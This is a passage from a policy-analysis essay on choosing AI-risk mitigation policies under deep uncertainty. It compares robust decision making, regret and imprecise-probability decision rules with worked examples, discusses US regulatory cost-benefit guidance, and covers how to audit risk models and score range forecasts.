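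If the village fully trusts that evidence, its best plan is Strategy A, which starts with pollution of 0.31 a year and raises it by at most 0.027 a year. Strategy G is much more cautious, starting at 0.01 and keeping a larger safety margin. Both plans adjust as the village learns about the threshold. The table gives each plan's average total value over 100 simulated years.

| True threshold | Strategy A | Strategy G | Regret of the worse choice |
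|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 |

When the threshold is 0.3, Strategy A learns too late. By the time the village cuts its pollution, the lake has already turned.

Lempert and Collins use two tests of robustness that the exercise repeats. The first weights a strategy's expected regret under the best-guess distribution by z, the decision maker's confidence in that guess, and its worst-case regret by 1 − z:

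V = z · (regret if the best guess is right) + (1 − z) · (worst-case regret)

The exercise simplifies this by using the two thresholds in the table. Strategy A then has the lower V only if the odds in favour of the evidence are better than 293.4 to 8.0, or about 37 to 1, so the village would have to be more than 97% confident. The second test sets a limit on acceptable regret, for example 12, whatever the village's confidence. Strategy G stays within that limit at every threshold tried, while Strategy A exceeds it when the threshold is below 0.6.

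ENGS 199.20 does not fully reproduce the original results, and its settings for Strategy G had to be estimated from a graph, so its figures are better as an illustration than as a finding. Lempert and Collins themselves found robust strategies preferable to maximising expected utility when a potentially catastrophic effect is deeply uncertain. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, extended the comparison of decision criteria to an integrated assessment model of climate change.

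The case for caution is unusually strong in the lake example because one mistake is 37 times worse than the other. In the running case, the largest regret from spending nothing is only about four and a half times the largest regret from spending 15%.

### What exists for AI

No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a model of AI catastrophe. RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where it uses RDM. Willis and colleagues' assessment for RAND didn't test policies against an AI catastrophe.

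*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025) makes a general case for these methods in a period when experts and decision makers are both sure to be surprised. Advocates of using them for AI governance have sketched a simulation in which governments, companies and members of the public interact, and an algorithm searches for combinations of policies that do well across tens of thousands of futures. They list the kinds of inputs the model would need but report no results.

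Jones's 2025 paper comes closest to this kind of testing. It plots when spending is worthwhile and runs simulations over five uncertain inputs, but the simulations don't test a fixed set of policies to find the futures in which each one fails. Doing so would need little more than the same formulas.

A more realistic study would have to build for AI much of what climate researchers already share. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) describes five standard socioeconomic pathways that modelers can test policies against, each with its own projections of population, productivity and carbon intensity. The slow and rapid scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel could be a start on an equivalent for AI. The relations between policies and outcomes would be harder to specify, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety spending reduces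 the risk of catastrophe.

### Whether robustness brings probabilities back in

RDM's supporters can't yet show a record of good long-term decisions, because the effects take decades to appear. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore examine the reasoning behind robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the policy that performs acceptably across the widest range of futures, and they raise two challenges.

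Choosing the policy that performs well across "the widest range" of futures seems to require a probability. Robustness is appealing because a policy may be best under someone's favourite distribution and disastrous under many others that the evidence allows. But to say "many", an analyst needs some way to measure how much of the range a policy covers, and a measure that weights the range evenly looks just like a uniform probability distribution. The earlier rules behind this approach made this equal weighting explicit. For example, the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, gives every possible probability assignment equal weight and picks the policy that is best under the largest share of them.

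If one of those assignments is the correct one and the measure gives the probability that each is correct, they can be averaged into a single probability, as with any second-order distribution. RDM would then be a roundabout way to maximise expected utility.

The choice of measure can also change the answer. The table shows the share of futures in which each policy's regret is at most 0.05 years, with φ back at 0.5. The last column samples evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there are as many futures between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 1% and 2%.

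| Policy | Acceptable futures, even sampling of δ₀ | Acceptable futures, logarithmic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 0% | 25% | 58% |
| Spend 5% | 37% | 70% |
| Spend 15% | 87% | 59% |

Spending 15% is the most robust policy in one column, and spending 5% is in the other. Neither way of sampling is more neutral.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer the reply, on RDM's behalf, that a measure over a set of probability distributions is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is correct. Some defenders of imprecise probabilities deny that exactly one is. They think the right response to poor evidence is the whole set, in which case the measure only describes how much of the set supports a policy. But Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure the reply will persuade people, and RDM's own literature often calls the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one. The reply also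 doesn't apply when the analyst counts futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

A more practical answer is to stop counting futures. RDM's developers have written that it "does not determine the best strategy", and that its purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. The sampling affects the shares in the table but not the boundaries. For example, spending 15% has a regret above 0.05 years when δ₀ is below 0.34%, however many futures the analyst places there. This answer works only for someone who uses RDM to explore a decision and leaves the choice to another rule or to the officials.

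### The judgement in the ranges

The boundaries are useful only if the analyst tests the relevant input values, and choosing a range for each input requires a judgement about likelihood. In Cai's climate example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4.0°C, a range it considers 66% likely to contain the true value. An analyst who samples only within that range excludes about a third of the probability before running the model.

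In the running case, the choice of policy can depend on the top of the probability range. If the bottom stays at 0.1%, spending nothing minimizes the largest regret when the top is below about 0.49%, spending 5% does so when the top is between 0.49% and 1.2%, and spending 15% does so when it is higher. The range used so far stops at 2% and leaves out the concerned group's 25%. Including it would raise the largest regret of spending nothing from 0.61 to 9.7 years, whereas lowering the bottom of the range to zero would raise the largest regret of spending 15% only from 0.14 to 0.18 years.

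Defenders can fairly say that deciding whether a value is plausible takes less knowledge than assigning it a probability. They can also start with a very wide range, or search outside the original one for futures that would overturn the result. Robalino and Lempert did such a search with inputs they had at first held fixed and found no plausible counterexample. For AI catastrophe, though, there is little data to rule out extreme values, and under minimax regret the most alarming values in a very wide range determine the decision. The analyst can at least publish the points at which the choice changes, here 0.49% and 1.2%, so that readers who would have chosen another range can see whether it would change the result.

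### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also object that robustness doesn't require settling for an acceptable result. Starr's rule selects the policy that is *best* in the most cases, and this too is a kind of robustness.

The usual defence of satisficing, from the economist Herbert Simon, is that searching for the best option takes time, so people sensibly stop at the first one that meets their standards. This explains why an analyst might sample 1,611 futures instead of billions, but not why a government choosing among three policies should ignore which is best. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that people may choose a good option even when they could have a better one without giving anything up. Mogensen and Thorstad don't need this controversial claim, since they can require acceptable performance and still rule out a policy if another does better in every future.

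One defence of robust satisficing draws on voting theory, treating each probability distribution in the set as a voter. Starr's rule is then plurality voting, in which everyone votes for one favourite, and robust satisficing is approval voting, in which everyone votes for all the options they find acceptable. A well-known flaw of plurality voting is that two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and let a third win.

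The same thing can happen in the running case. With logarithmic sampling, spending 15% is the best policy for 42% of the values of δ₀, spending nothing for 36% and spending 5% for 22%, so Starr's rule picks 15%. If someone adds the option of spending 25%, it becomes the best policy for the highest values of δ₀, and the share for spending 15% falls to 31%. The rule then picks spending nothing, whose share is still 36%, only because a second expensive policy was added. This is a serious defect, since anyone can divide a policy into several slightly different versions.

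Approval voting avoids the problem only if the standard for approval doesn't depend on which options are available, and regret does. Adding the 25% option raises the regret of spending 15% above 0.05 years when δ₀ is above about 1.9%. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard instead of the regret measure that RDM studies normally use. They add that regret is a strange way to think about catastrophe, because every policy would have zero regret if unstoppable runaway warming were about to make the planet uninhabitable. RDM's developers prefer regret because decision makers don't want to look foolish later for passing over a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than vote-splitting, though they concede that another voting method might be better than the two they compare.

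Another advantage of a fixed standard in the running case is that the top-ranked policy doesn't depend on how the analyst samples δ₀. Every policy's loss rises with δ₀, so each policy is acceptable from the bottom of the range up to some limit, and the policy with the highest limit ranks first. If the standard is a loss of at most one year of consumption, the limit is 1.0% for spending 15%, 0.91% for spending 5% and 0.82% for spending nothing. But someone has to set the standard, and the top-ranked policy changes with it. Spending nothing ranks first if the standard is stricter than about 0.36 years, spending 5% if it is between 0.36 and 0.65 years, and spending 15% if it is looser. An official who decides that half a year's consumption is an acceptable loss has therefore chosen the 5% policy without giving any probability of catastrophe.

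## Choosing an action when only bounds are available

A government that accepts a range of 0.1% to 2% for δ₀ still has to choose one budget. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities, but these give different answers even on toy problems. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, applies five of them to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Two of the rules each select a single bet, but they select different ones. The other three rules leave three to five bets to choose from.

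Troffaes assumes that the decision doesn't change the uncertain quantity. The running case meets this condition because δ₀ is the risk before any mitigation.

### Rules that only eliminate

Some rules strike policies off the list and say nothing about how to choose among those that remain. They differ in what it takes to remove a policy:

- Interval dominance removes a policy if its lowest expected loss over the range is higher than another policy's highest.
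- Maximality removes a policy if one other policy has a lower expected loss under every probability in the range.
- E-admissibility removes a policy if, under every probability in the range, some other policy has a lower expected loss. The better policy can change from one probability to the next.

With δ₀ between 0.1% and 2%, none of these rules eliminates any of the three policies. Their ranges of expected loss overlap, so interval dominance rules none of them out. Each policy is also best for some value of δ₀ in that range, so the other two rules keep all three as well.

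Interval dominance is very weak because it compares one policy's best case with another's worst. If the range were 1% to 2%, spending 15% would be best throughout, yet interval dominance would still keep all three policies. With the bottom of the range at 1%, it would remove even spending nothing only if the top were below about 1.26%. Its advantage is speed, since by Troffaes' count, 100 policies require 200 expected-loss calculations for interval dominance and 9,900 for maximality. The stricter rules also remove every policy that interval dominance removes, so an analyst with a long list can apply interval dominance first.

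Maximality and E-admissibility give the same answer for the three policies here, but they can differ. Suppose waste raises the cost of the 5% programme by 0.04 years of consumption (about 15 days). Spending nothing now is then better than the 5% programme when δ₀ is below 0.52%, and spending 15% is better when δ₀ is above 0.39%. The 5% programme is therefore never the best choice, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality keeps it because neither alternative is better over the whole range of δ₀.

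Troffaes gives a reason to favour E-admissibility here. A lottery with a 45% chance of spending 15% and a 55% chance of spending nothing would have a lower expected loss than the wasteful programme at every value of δ₀. Few governments would set a budget by lottery, but it is hard to defend a policy that does worse than this lottery whatever the risk.

### Rules that always name a policy

The best-known rule of the other kind, from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, is to choose the policy whose highest expected loss over the set of probabilities is lowest. A less pessimistic version weights each policy's worst case by α and its best case by 1 − α. Minimax regret, which the previous section applied to futures, also works for such a set.

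| Rule | δ₀ from 0.1% to 2% | δ₀ from 0.1% to 0.5% | δ₀ from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 0%, 5%, 15% | 0%, 5%, 15% | 0%, 5%, 15% |
| Maximality | 0%, 5%, 15% | 0%, 5% | 15% |
| E-admissibility | 0%, 5%, 15% | 0%, 5% | 15% |
| Worst case | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Weight α on the worst case | 0% if α is below 0.10, 5% up to 0.25, then 15% | 0% if α is below 0.49, then 5% | 15% for any α |
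| Minimax regret | 15% | 5% | 15% |

In the middle column, spending 5% ranks above spending nothing under minimax regret, but only by less than a day's consumption per person, so this entry shouldn't carry much weight.

Narrowing the range can only shorten the list of policies left by the eliminating rules, which Troffaes considers an advantage. The worst-case rule usually gives a single policy even under complete ignorance. If δ₀ could be anything from 0 to 100%, the budget would still be 15%, the same as for a range of 1% to 2%. An official who sees only the budget therefore can't tell how much the analyst knew.

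### The probability hidden in the weight

Every policy's loss in the running case rises with δ₀. Call the bottom of the range a and the top b. Each policy then has its best case at a and its worst case at b, so its weighted score is

W(s) = α · L(s, b) + (1 − α) · L(s, a)

Substituting the earlier formula for the loss, L(s, d) = k(s) + 122 · r(s) · d, gives

W(s) = k(s) + 122 · r(s) · [αb + (1 − α)a] = L(s, a + α(b − a))

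So the weighted rule ranks the policies exactly as they would be ranked using a single estimate of a + α(b − a). With a range of 0.1% to 2%, an α of 0.5 gives the same ranking as an estimate of 1.05%, the mean of a uniform distribution over the range. At α = 1 the estimate is b, so the worst-case rule gives the same ranking as using the upper end of the range.

The result for the worst-case rule holds as long as every loss rises with δ₀. The result for the weighted rule also requires the losses to be linear in δ₀, because otherwise the same α could correspond to a different estimate under each policy.

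Someone who adopts the rule because they can't defend a probability of 1.05% has to defend an α of 0.5 and both ends of the range instead, which rather undermines the reason for using the rule.

When there are only two policies and their losses are linear in the probability, minimax regret also relies on a hidden estimate, because it selects the policy that would be best at the midpoint of the range. Adding a third policy can change this. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 1.1%, with a midpoint of 0.6%, and the government is choosing between spending 5% and spending 15%. Minimax regret selects 15%, which is also the better policy at the midpoint. If the government adds the option of spending nothing, the largest regret of spending 15% rises from 0.102 to 0.137 years, while the largest regret of spending 5% stays at 0.113. Minimax regret then selects 5%, even though the only change was to add an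 option that is not selected.

### A pause that hands over the lead

The equivalence fails when a policy lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose a careful AI developer is narrowly ahead of a less careful rival, and a government can make the leader pause. The pause would reduce the danger by giving more time for safety research, but it might also let the rival take the lead.

In this invented example, experts disagree about whether safety depends mostly on time or on the care of whoever is in front. The probability that care matters most, π, lies between 20% and 80%. The table gives only the probability of extinction and omits the cost of each policy.

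| Policy | Risk if time matters most | Risk if care matters most | Range of risk for π from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 3% | 0.5% | 1.0% to 2.5% |
| Pause | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% to 2.1% |
| Slow down but keep the lead | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Going ahead is most dangerous when π is 20%, and pausing is most dangerous when π is 80%, so no single value of π is the worst case for both. The worst-case rule compares 2.5%, which only one expert believes, with 2.1%, which only another believes, and selects slowing down, at 1.9%.

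Yet no expert in the set would choose to slow down. Pausing is safest when π is below about 56% and going ahead is safest when it is above, and the safer of the two never carries a risk above 1.61%. In Troffaes' coin example, the worst-case rule likewise picks a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, even though for every possible chance of heads, some other bet has a higher expected payoff.

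The weighted rule is no better at reproducing the choices an estimate would lead to. It recommends pausing for any α up to 0.83 and slowing down for higher values. It never recommends going ahead, even though that is the safest policy for about two-fifths of the values of π. Minimax regret also recommends slowing down.

A government that doubts all its experts may prefer the slowdown, because its risk is 1.9% whichever of them is right. But tossing a coin between going ahead and pausing would give a lower risk, between 1.55% and 1.70%, wherever π lies. E-admissibility rules out the slowdown but doesn't help the government choose between the other two.

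Most of the AI risk policies that people argue about are probably more like the pause than like Jones's spending. Export controls, open release of models and limits on computing power could each reduce one danger while adding to another, so an analyst can't find the cautious policy by entering the highest probability in the range.

### Turning down a sure gain

Elga's objection to imprecise probabilities applies to the decision rules as well as the sets of probabilities. It concerns losses like the one in the earlier ticket example, where someone with a range of probabilities refuses two bets in turn and misses a certain profit. Elga thinks a rational person who cares only about money and knows both offers are coming must take at least one.

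Suppose one research programme pays off only if future AI resembles today's systems, and another pays off only if it doesn't. Each costs $10 billion and yields $25 billion in benefits if its assumption holds, so funding both guarantees a net gain of $5 billion. An agency with a single probability for the resemblance will fund the first programme if that probability is above 40% and the second if it is below 60%, so it always funds at least one. At 70%, for example, it would fund only the first, for an expected net gain of $7.5 billion. An agency with a range of 10% to 80% can refuse both, because neither programme is worth funding at every probability in the range.

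E-admissibility permits the agency to refuse each programme but doesn't require it to. The worst-case rule does require it to refuse each programme considered alone, because the first has an expected loss of $7.5 billion at one end of the range and the second has an expected loss of $5 billion at the other. But if the agency knows that both proposals are coming, the same rule requires it to fund both, because together they have no expected loss anywhere in the range.

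The obvious repair is to require that a sequence of choices be acceptable as a whole. Elga objects that this makes the past matter in a way that is hard to justify. Someone who has just refused the first bet would have to accept the second, while someone who was never offered the first could refuse the second, even though both face the same prospects from then on.

Defenders can reply that people often judge a choice as part of a plan, or that two reasonable decisions can add up to a result nobody would have chosen. The first reply seems fairly strong for a government that can foresee both proposals, because agencies can put related proposals before one committee, and a finance ministry exists partly to review them together.

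In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) acknowledges that many critics find it far-fetched to say a rational person must take one side of every bet. But officials still have to set some budget, and Phillips-Robins follows the economist Milton Friedman in treating any such decision as if it came from a probability. On this view, the idea of unquantifiable uncertainty is incoherent in practical policymaking.

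A choice doesn't always reveal a single probability. A government that spends 5% in the running case acts as though δ₀ were between 0.29% and 0.57%, but its choice doesn't narrow the range further. Some choices, such as slowing down in the pause example, fit no probability at all.

*Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a classic experiment with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. If they acted on a single probability, they would have to think that the second urn was less than half red and also less than half blue, which is impossible.

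Friedman's defenders can call these people irrational. Farber concedes the point for a laboratory, where the subjects know exactly what the urn could contain, but not for the world outside it. Two contradictory models of a danger are a sign that nobody understands the process well, and both could be wrong, as if the urn turned out to contain green balls that nobody had considered possible.

### Plans that a test can overturn

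Another problem with the worst-case rule is that a government following it may make a plan and then abandon that plan no matter what it learns. Troffaes reports that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against the rule for sequential decisions, comparing it with E-admissibility.

Dilation, in which every possible test result widens the range, gives a simple example. Suppose everyone agrees that δ₀ is 0.4%, which makes 5% the best budget. The government is about to run a safety test that will leave a range of 0 to 0.8% whether the AI system passes or fails. Spending 15% has the lowest loss at 0.8%, so a government following the worst-case rule would spend 15% after either result.

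The government can foresee this. It currently estimates that spending 15% instead of 5% would waste about 14 days of consumption per person, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount to cancel a free test or to stop its future self from acting on the result.

The government could commit to the 5% budget in advance and keep to it after the test. That works, but it means overriding the rule when it is supposed to guide the decision. Alternatively, the analyst could start with a wider set, so that δ₀ already ranges from 0 to 0.8% before the test. The government would then consistently choose 15% before and after the test, but the wider set would discard the one thing everyone agreed on.

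After the test, E-admissibility allows all three budgets, including the 5% that the government had already chosen, so it doesn't force the change of plan. But it doesn't forbid a switch either, and consistency therefore depends on the government having some reason to keep the 5%.

### Policies that a wide set leaves unranked

If the credal set is wide enough, a government may be unable to rank even policies that seem far apart in value. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has made this argument about charity. Paying for bed nets against malaria does far more immediate good than granting wishes to sick children. But both donations have indirect effects, such as those on population and economic growth, that could last for centuries and outweigh the immediate good. If the evidence about those effects is poor, a reasonable credal set will contain some members that favour the nets and some that favour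 the wishes. Under maximality, a donor who cares about the whole future then has no obligation to prefer the nets.

This differs from a tie, which a small improvement to either side would break. In the running case, with δ₀ between 0.1% and 2%, suppose the 15% programme cost 18 fewer days of consumption per person. Maximality still wouldn't rank it above spending nothing, because the programme was originally about 50 days worse under the most reassuring member of the set.

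Indirect effects can also undo a ranking that looks secure. With δ₀ between 1% and 2%, spending 15% beats spending nothing by at least 0.22 years, so only the 15% policy is maximal. But Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might reduce total risk by getting society through its most dangerous period sooner.

If heavy spending on mitigation slowed growth, it could prolong that period. An extra extinction risk of 0.18 percentage points, valued like the rest of the risk, would cancel the 0.22 years. If the analyst includes that possibility in the set for a δ₀ of 1%, maximality no longer ranks the two policies.

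Maximality permits either budget in such a case rather than recommending inaction, so the government can decide on other grounds, such as public consent or how easily it could reverse the policy. Mogensen's conclusion is uncomfortable mainly for people who expected the long-term effects to settle the question.

A government that switches back and forth between permitted budgets would pay for both without getting the benefit of either, and would look irrational from outside. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove something similar for AI systems that learn people's preferences from their choices. Someone who must choose between options they can't compare may choose at random, and so reverse the choice another time. The system will then treat the reversal as faulty reasoning. Benavoli and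 colleagues conclude that such systems need to allow for incomplete preferences.

An analyst who wants to rank every policy has to either narrow the set or adopt a rule that always gives an answer. Narrowing the set is better if there is evidence on the disputed effect, which here is whether mitigation would slow growth and by how much. A worst-case rule gives an answer without that evidence, but the answer depends on the most alarming claim anyone has added to the set.

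### Proposals for US regulators

American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The September 2003 version has one short passage on dangers whose probability can't be quantified. It lets an agency describe several plausible scenarios without giving their relative likelihoods, add any information that might help readers judge which is most likely, and consider more research before making a rule. Farber complains that the passage doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or how to use the results.

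In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Farber lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood agencies may be unable to estimate, and recommends telling agencies about two techniques, RDM and the weighted rule, which economists call α-maxmin. To use the weighted rule, officials would identify the best and worst plausible outcomes and decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. Farber likes the rule because the arithmetic is simple and elected or appointed officials make the value judgement where legislators and journalists can see it.

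The questions are easy to understand, but the first two affect the decision more than they seem to. With a range of 0.1% to 2%, an official needs an α above 0.25 to justify spending 15%. If the range extends to the concerned group's 25%, any α above about 0.02 is enough. In that case, whoever decides which outcomes are "plausible" has nearly made the decision before the official says anything about optimism.

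Farber also suggests that α-maxmin can express a wish to minimise regret, over missed opportunities as well as disasters. That makes sense as a motive, but α-maxmin and minimax regret are different rules. With δ₀ between 0.1% and 2%, an official would spend 15% under minimax regret but 5% under α-maxmin with α set at 0.2.

Another model in Farber's survey, by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, keeps a second-order distribution and adds an aversion to not knowing which probability is right. The decision then depends on the shape of the distribution, whereas an ordinary expected-loss calculation uses only its mean. Suppose δ₀ is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. At the mean of 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 5%. If the decision maker squares each expected loss before averaging, which gives large losses more weight, the best policy is to spend 15%. Farber thinks the model suits cases where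 analysts know all the candidate distributions and can put weights on them, which may be impossible when the uncertainty is deeper.

Among legal scholars, Cass Sunstein has moved furthest towards the worst-case rule. He was a leading critic of the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against serious threats without waiting for firm probabilities, but he proposed several versions of it for catastrophes. These range from requiring regulators only to take very unlikely catastrophes into account to requiring them to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Farber reports that Sunstein has since endorsed worst-case choice for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards. Farber still finds the rule too blunt where precaution is expensive.

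In the same month, the same institute published an opposing proposal by Phillips-Robins, who would have agencies quantify costs and benefits even for extinction risks. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle as "theoretically unjustified, practically indeterminate" and politically unrealistic. The charge of indeterminacy fits the pause example well, since both going ahead and pausing could lead to extinction, and a principle of simply avoiding catastrophe gives no reason to prefer either.

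When a result rests on an uncertain estimate of a tiny probability of an enormous loss, Phillips-Robins would require the agency to justify its policy in words as well as numbers. Agencies would also send the White House annual plans with expert estimates of the probability and size of catastrophes in their field, and they could no longer ignore a risk just because it fell below an arbitrary threshold, as some do now. These requirements would at least produce estimates that other people could dispute. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory assessment that put a value on controlling misaligned AI.

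When OMB invited comments on a draft revision of the Circular in 2023, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, asked it to include catastrophic and existential risks in the analysis. The final version replaced the 2003 text in November 2023. Among other changes, it lowered the rate at which agencies discount future benefits, which favours policies that prevent distant harms.

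According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, that version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 Circular. The passage Farber criticised is therefore back in the guidance.

The executive order that requires agencies to show that benefits justify costs is still in effect, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, but a January 2025 order also requires them to repeal ten existing rules for each new one. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) criticises an October 2025 memo from the OMB office that reviews regulations. An agency that wanted to regulate AI developers might find the ten-for-one requirement a bigger obstacle than the choice between α-maxmin and expected loss.

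The Circular also covers only formal rulemaking, so it would apply to a regulation requiring AI companies to test their models, but not to a decision by Congress to spend 5% or 15% of GDP on safety. Even for a regulation, an agency that used the worst-case rule or kept every E-admissible option open would have to defend that choice itself.

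## Checking an encoding and reporting it against a risk threshold

Reviewers can't check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as they can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out in their paper on a workshop of 22 experts that nobody can show a risk model is accurate until the outcomes arrive, and the models exist to help prevent those outcomes. Reviewers wouldn't learn much by waiting either, because a safe decade is very likely whether δ₀ is 0.1% or 2%.

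A reviewer can still check whether the range follows from the evidence and whether the recommendation follows from the range.

### An audit of the running case

Suppose an analyst puts δ₀ between 0.1% and 2% and, using minimax regret, recommends spending 15% of GDP. The reviewer can first check whether any switching points lie inside that range. Both do (0.29% and 0.57%), so the recommendation depends on the decision rule as well as the range.

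The reviewer then traces each endpoint to its evidence. The bottom of the range matches the sceptics' median from the 2023 debate, but that estimate is for a different event, period and set of policies. The top matches the highest value in Jones's main simulation, which is a modelling choice rather than a panel's estimate. Spreading each group's risk evenly over the years to 2100 gives a ten-year risk of about 0.013% for the sceptics and 3.7% for the concerned group, whose total is 25%. Minimax regret still selects 15% for this wider range. Because every endpoint is somewhat arbitrary, the reviewer should also check how far it can move without changing the selection. With the bottom at 0.1%, the top could fall to about 1.2% before minimax regret selected 5%.

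It also matters who the experts were. Some risk modelers have tried using language models as simulated experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant field. Some participants in the workshop worried that this approach is new and lacks empirical support, though there was also strong interest in testing it. Jackson and colleagues also worry that it is circular, since the systems supplying the estimates would be closely related to the systems being assessed.

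The analyst fixed φ, the share of the risk that spending can remove, at one half. To test the dependence assumptions, the reviewer lets φ range from 20% to 80%. If any value of φ can occur with any value of δ₀, spending 15% still has the smallest worst-case regret. But the most dangerous AI may also be the hardest to make safe. If φ falls steadily from 80% when δ₀ is 0.1% to 20% when δ₀ is 2%, the worst-case regrets of spending 5% and spending 15% differ by no more than a day's consumption per person.

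Checking every pair of inputs for dependence is rarely practical. Five inputs make ten pairs, and ten make 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence. A reviewer can begin with inputs that share an obvious cause. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

The next check is to rerun the analysis with a different model structure. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) similarly suggests that scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) repeat an assessment with alternative structural choices. Here the obvious alternative is to count the cost of mitigation in all ten years, which corrects the apparent mix of units in Jones's calibration. This raises the switching points to 2.9% and 5.7%. The whole range from 0.1% to 2% now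 lies below them, so spending nothing is the best policy throughout that range, and the analysis no longer supports the recommendation of 15%.

Finally, the reviewer finds out which input matters most by varying each one while keeping the others at Jones's baseline.

| Input | Values tried | Gain from spending 15% instead of nothing (years of consumption) |
|---|---|---|
| Years of mitigation cost counted | 10 or 1 | −1.37 or 0.22 |
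| δ₀ | 0.1% to 2% | −0.14 to 0.61 |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 10% to 90% | −0.09 to 0.41 |
| φ | 20% to 80% | −0.02 to 0.45 |
| Value of life | 0.5 to 1.5 times the baseline | 0.02 to 0.42 |

The answer to the accounting question changes the result about twice as much as varying δ₀ across its entire disputed range, and an economist could probably settle that question far sooner than experts could agree on the risk. The analyst should have it settled before paying for another expert survey. However, the table changes only one input at a time, so it can't show links between inputs, such as the one between φ and δ₀.

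Once the accounting is settled, the reviewer can estimate the value of further research on δ₀. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proposes calculating this across the whole credal set, which gives a range of values. For the four distributions compared earlier, all with a mean of 1%, the value of learning δ₀ before choosing ranged from zero to 58 days of consumption.

Experiments can test some parts of a risk model even when nobody can test the whole. In uplift studies, researchers give novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a challenge. A reviewer can compare the measured gain with the gain the risk model assumed. No comparable experiment exists for φ, but the analyst can at least list each assumption with its evidence and revisit it when something relevant changes. Workshop participants generally preferred updating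 in response to changes over updating on a fixed schedule, and gave the release of a much more capable AI model as one trigger.

### Why ranges are hard to score

Forecasters also give ranges for events in the next few years, and it would help if reviewers could score these. One possible test is calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A thousand forecasts of 0.1% to 2% pass if between 1 and 20 of the events happen.

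A forecaster who always answers "0 to 1" passes too, although that range is uninformative. The test also doesn't work for a single event. A forecast of 0.1% to 2% fails whatever happens, because the number of events must be 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.001 and 0.02. Even a pass on a long series is limited evidence. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains that a set of predictions can be calibrated without containing the true probabilities, and that checking directly whether it contains them takes many observed outcomes.

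One way to extend the Brier score to ranges is to measure the squared error from the end nearer the outcome, but then a forecast of "0 to 1" never incurs a penalty. A score that rewards narrow ranges would discourage that forecast, but it creates other reasons to misreport. For example, if the score uses the farther end, any single number inside the range does better than the range whatever happens, so forecasters will hide their uncertainty.

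Adding a width penalty to the nearer-end penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the width penalty is 0.25 times the width, a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 50% gets the best expected score by reporting 25% to 75%. A higher width penalty would remove that incentive but would also push forecasters whose beliefs really are ranges to report narrower ones.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane studied a generalised Brier score for lower and upper probabilities in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011). In 2012 they proved that no continuous single-number score is strictly proper for such forecasts. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this theorem to argue that James Joyce cannot consistently hold, as he does, both that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational and that beliefs should be imprecise.

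Newer work tries to get around the theorem by changing what the forecaster knows or does. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the difficulty to indecision, because each probability in an expert's set favours a different report and the expert has no way to choose among them. The decision maker can help by announcing how they will resolve the range, for example by averaging it or using the worst case.

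An expert who knows exactly how the decision maker will combine the two ends of a range can misreport both without changing the result. Suppose a government announces that it will give the top of the range a weight of 0.25 and the bottom a weight of 0.75. An expert who believes 0.1% to 2% could report 0.4% to 1.1% instead, because both ranges have a weighted average of 0.575%. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision maker reveal only the probability that it will use each possible rule for combining the ends, and they randomise the score with the same probabilities. If the government might also use the opposite weights, under which the averages are 1.525% and 0.925%, the expert has a reason to report both ends accurately.

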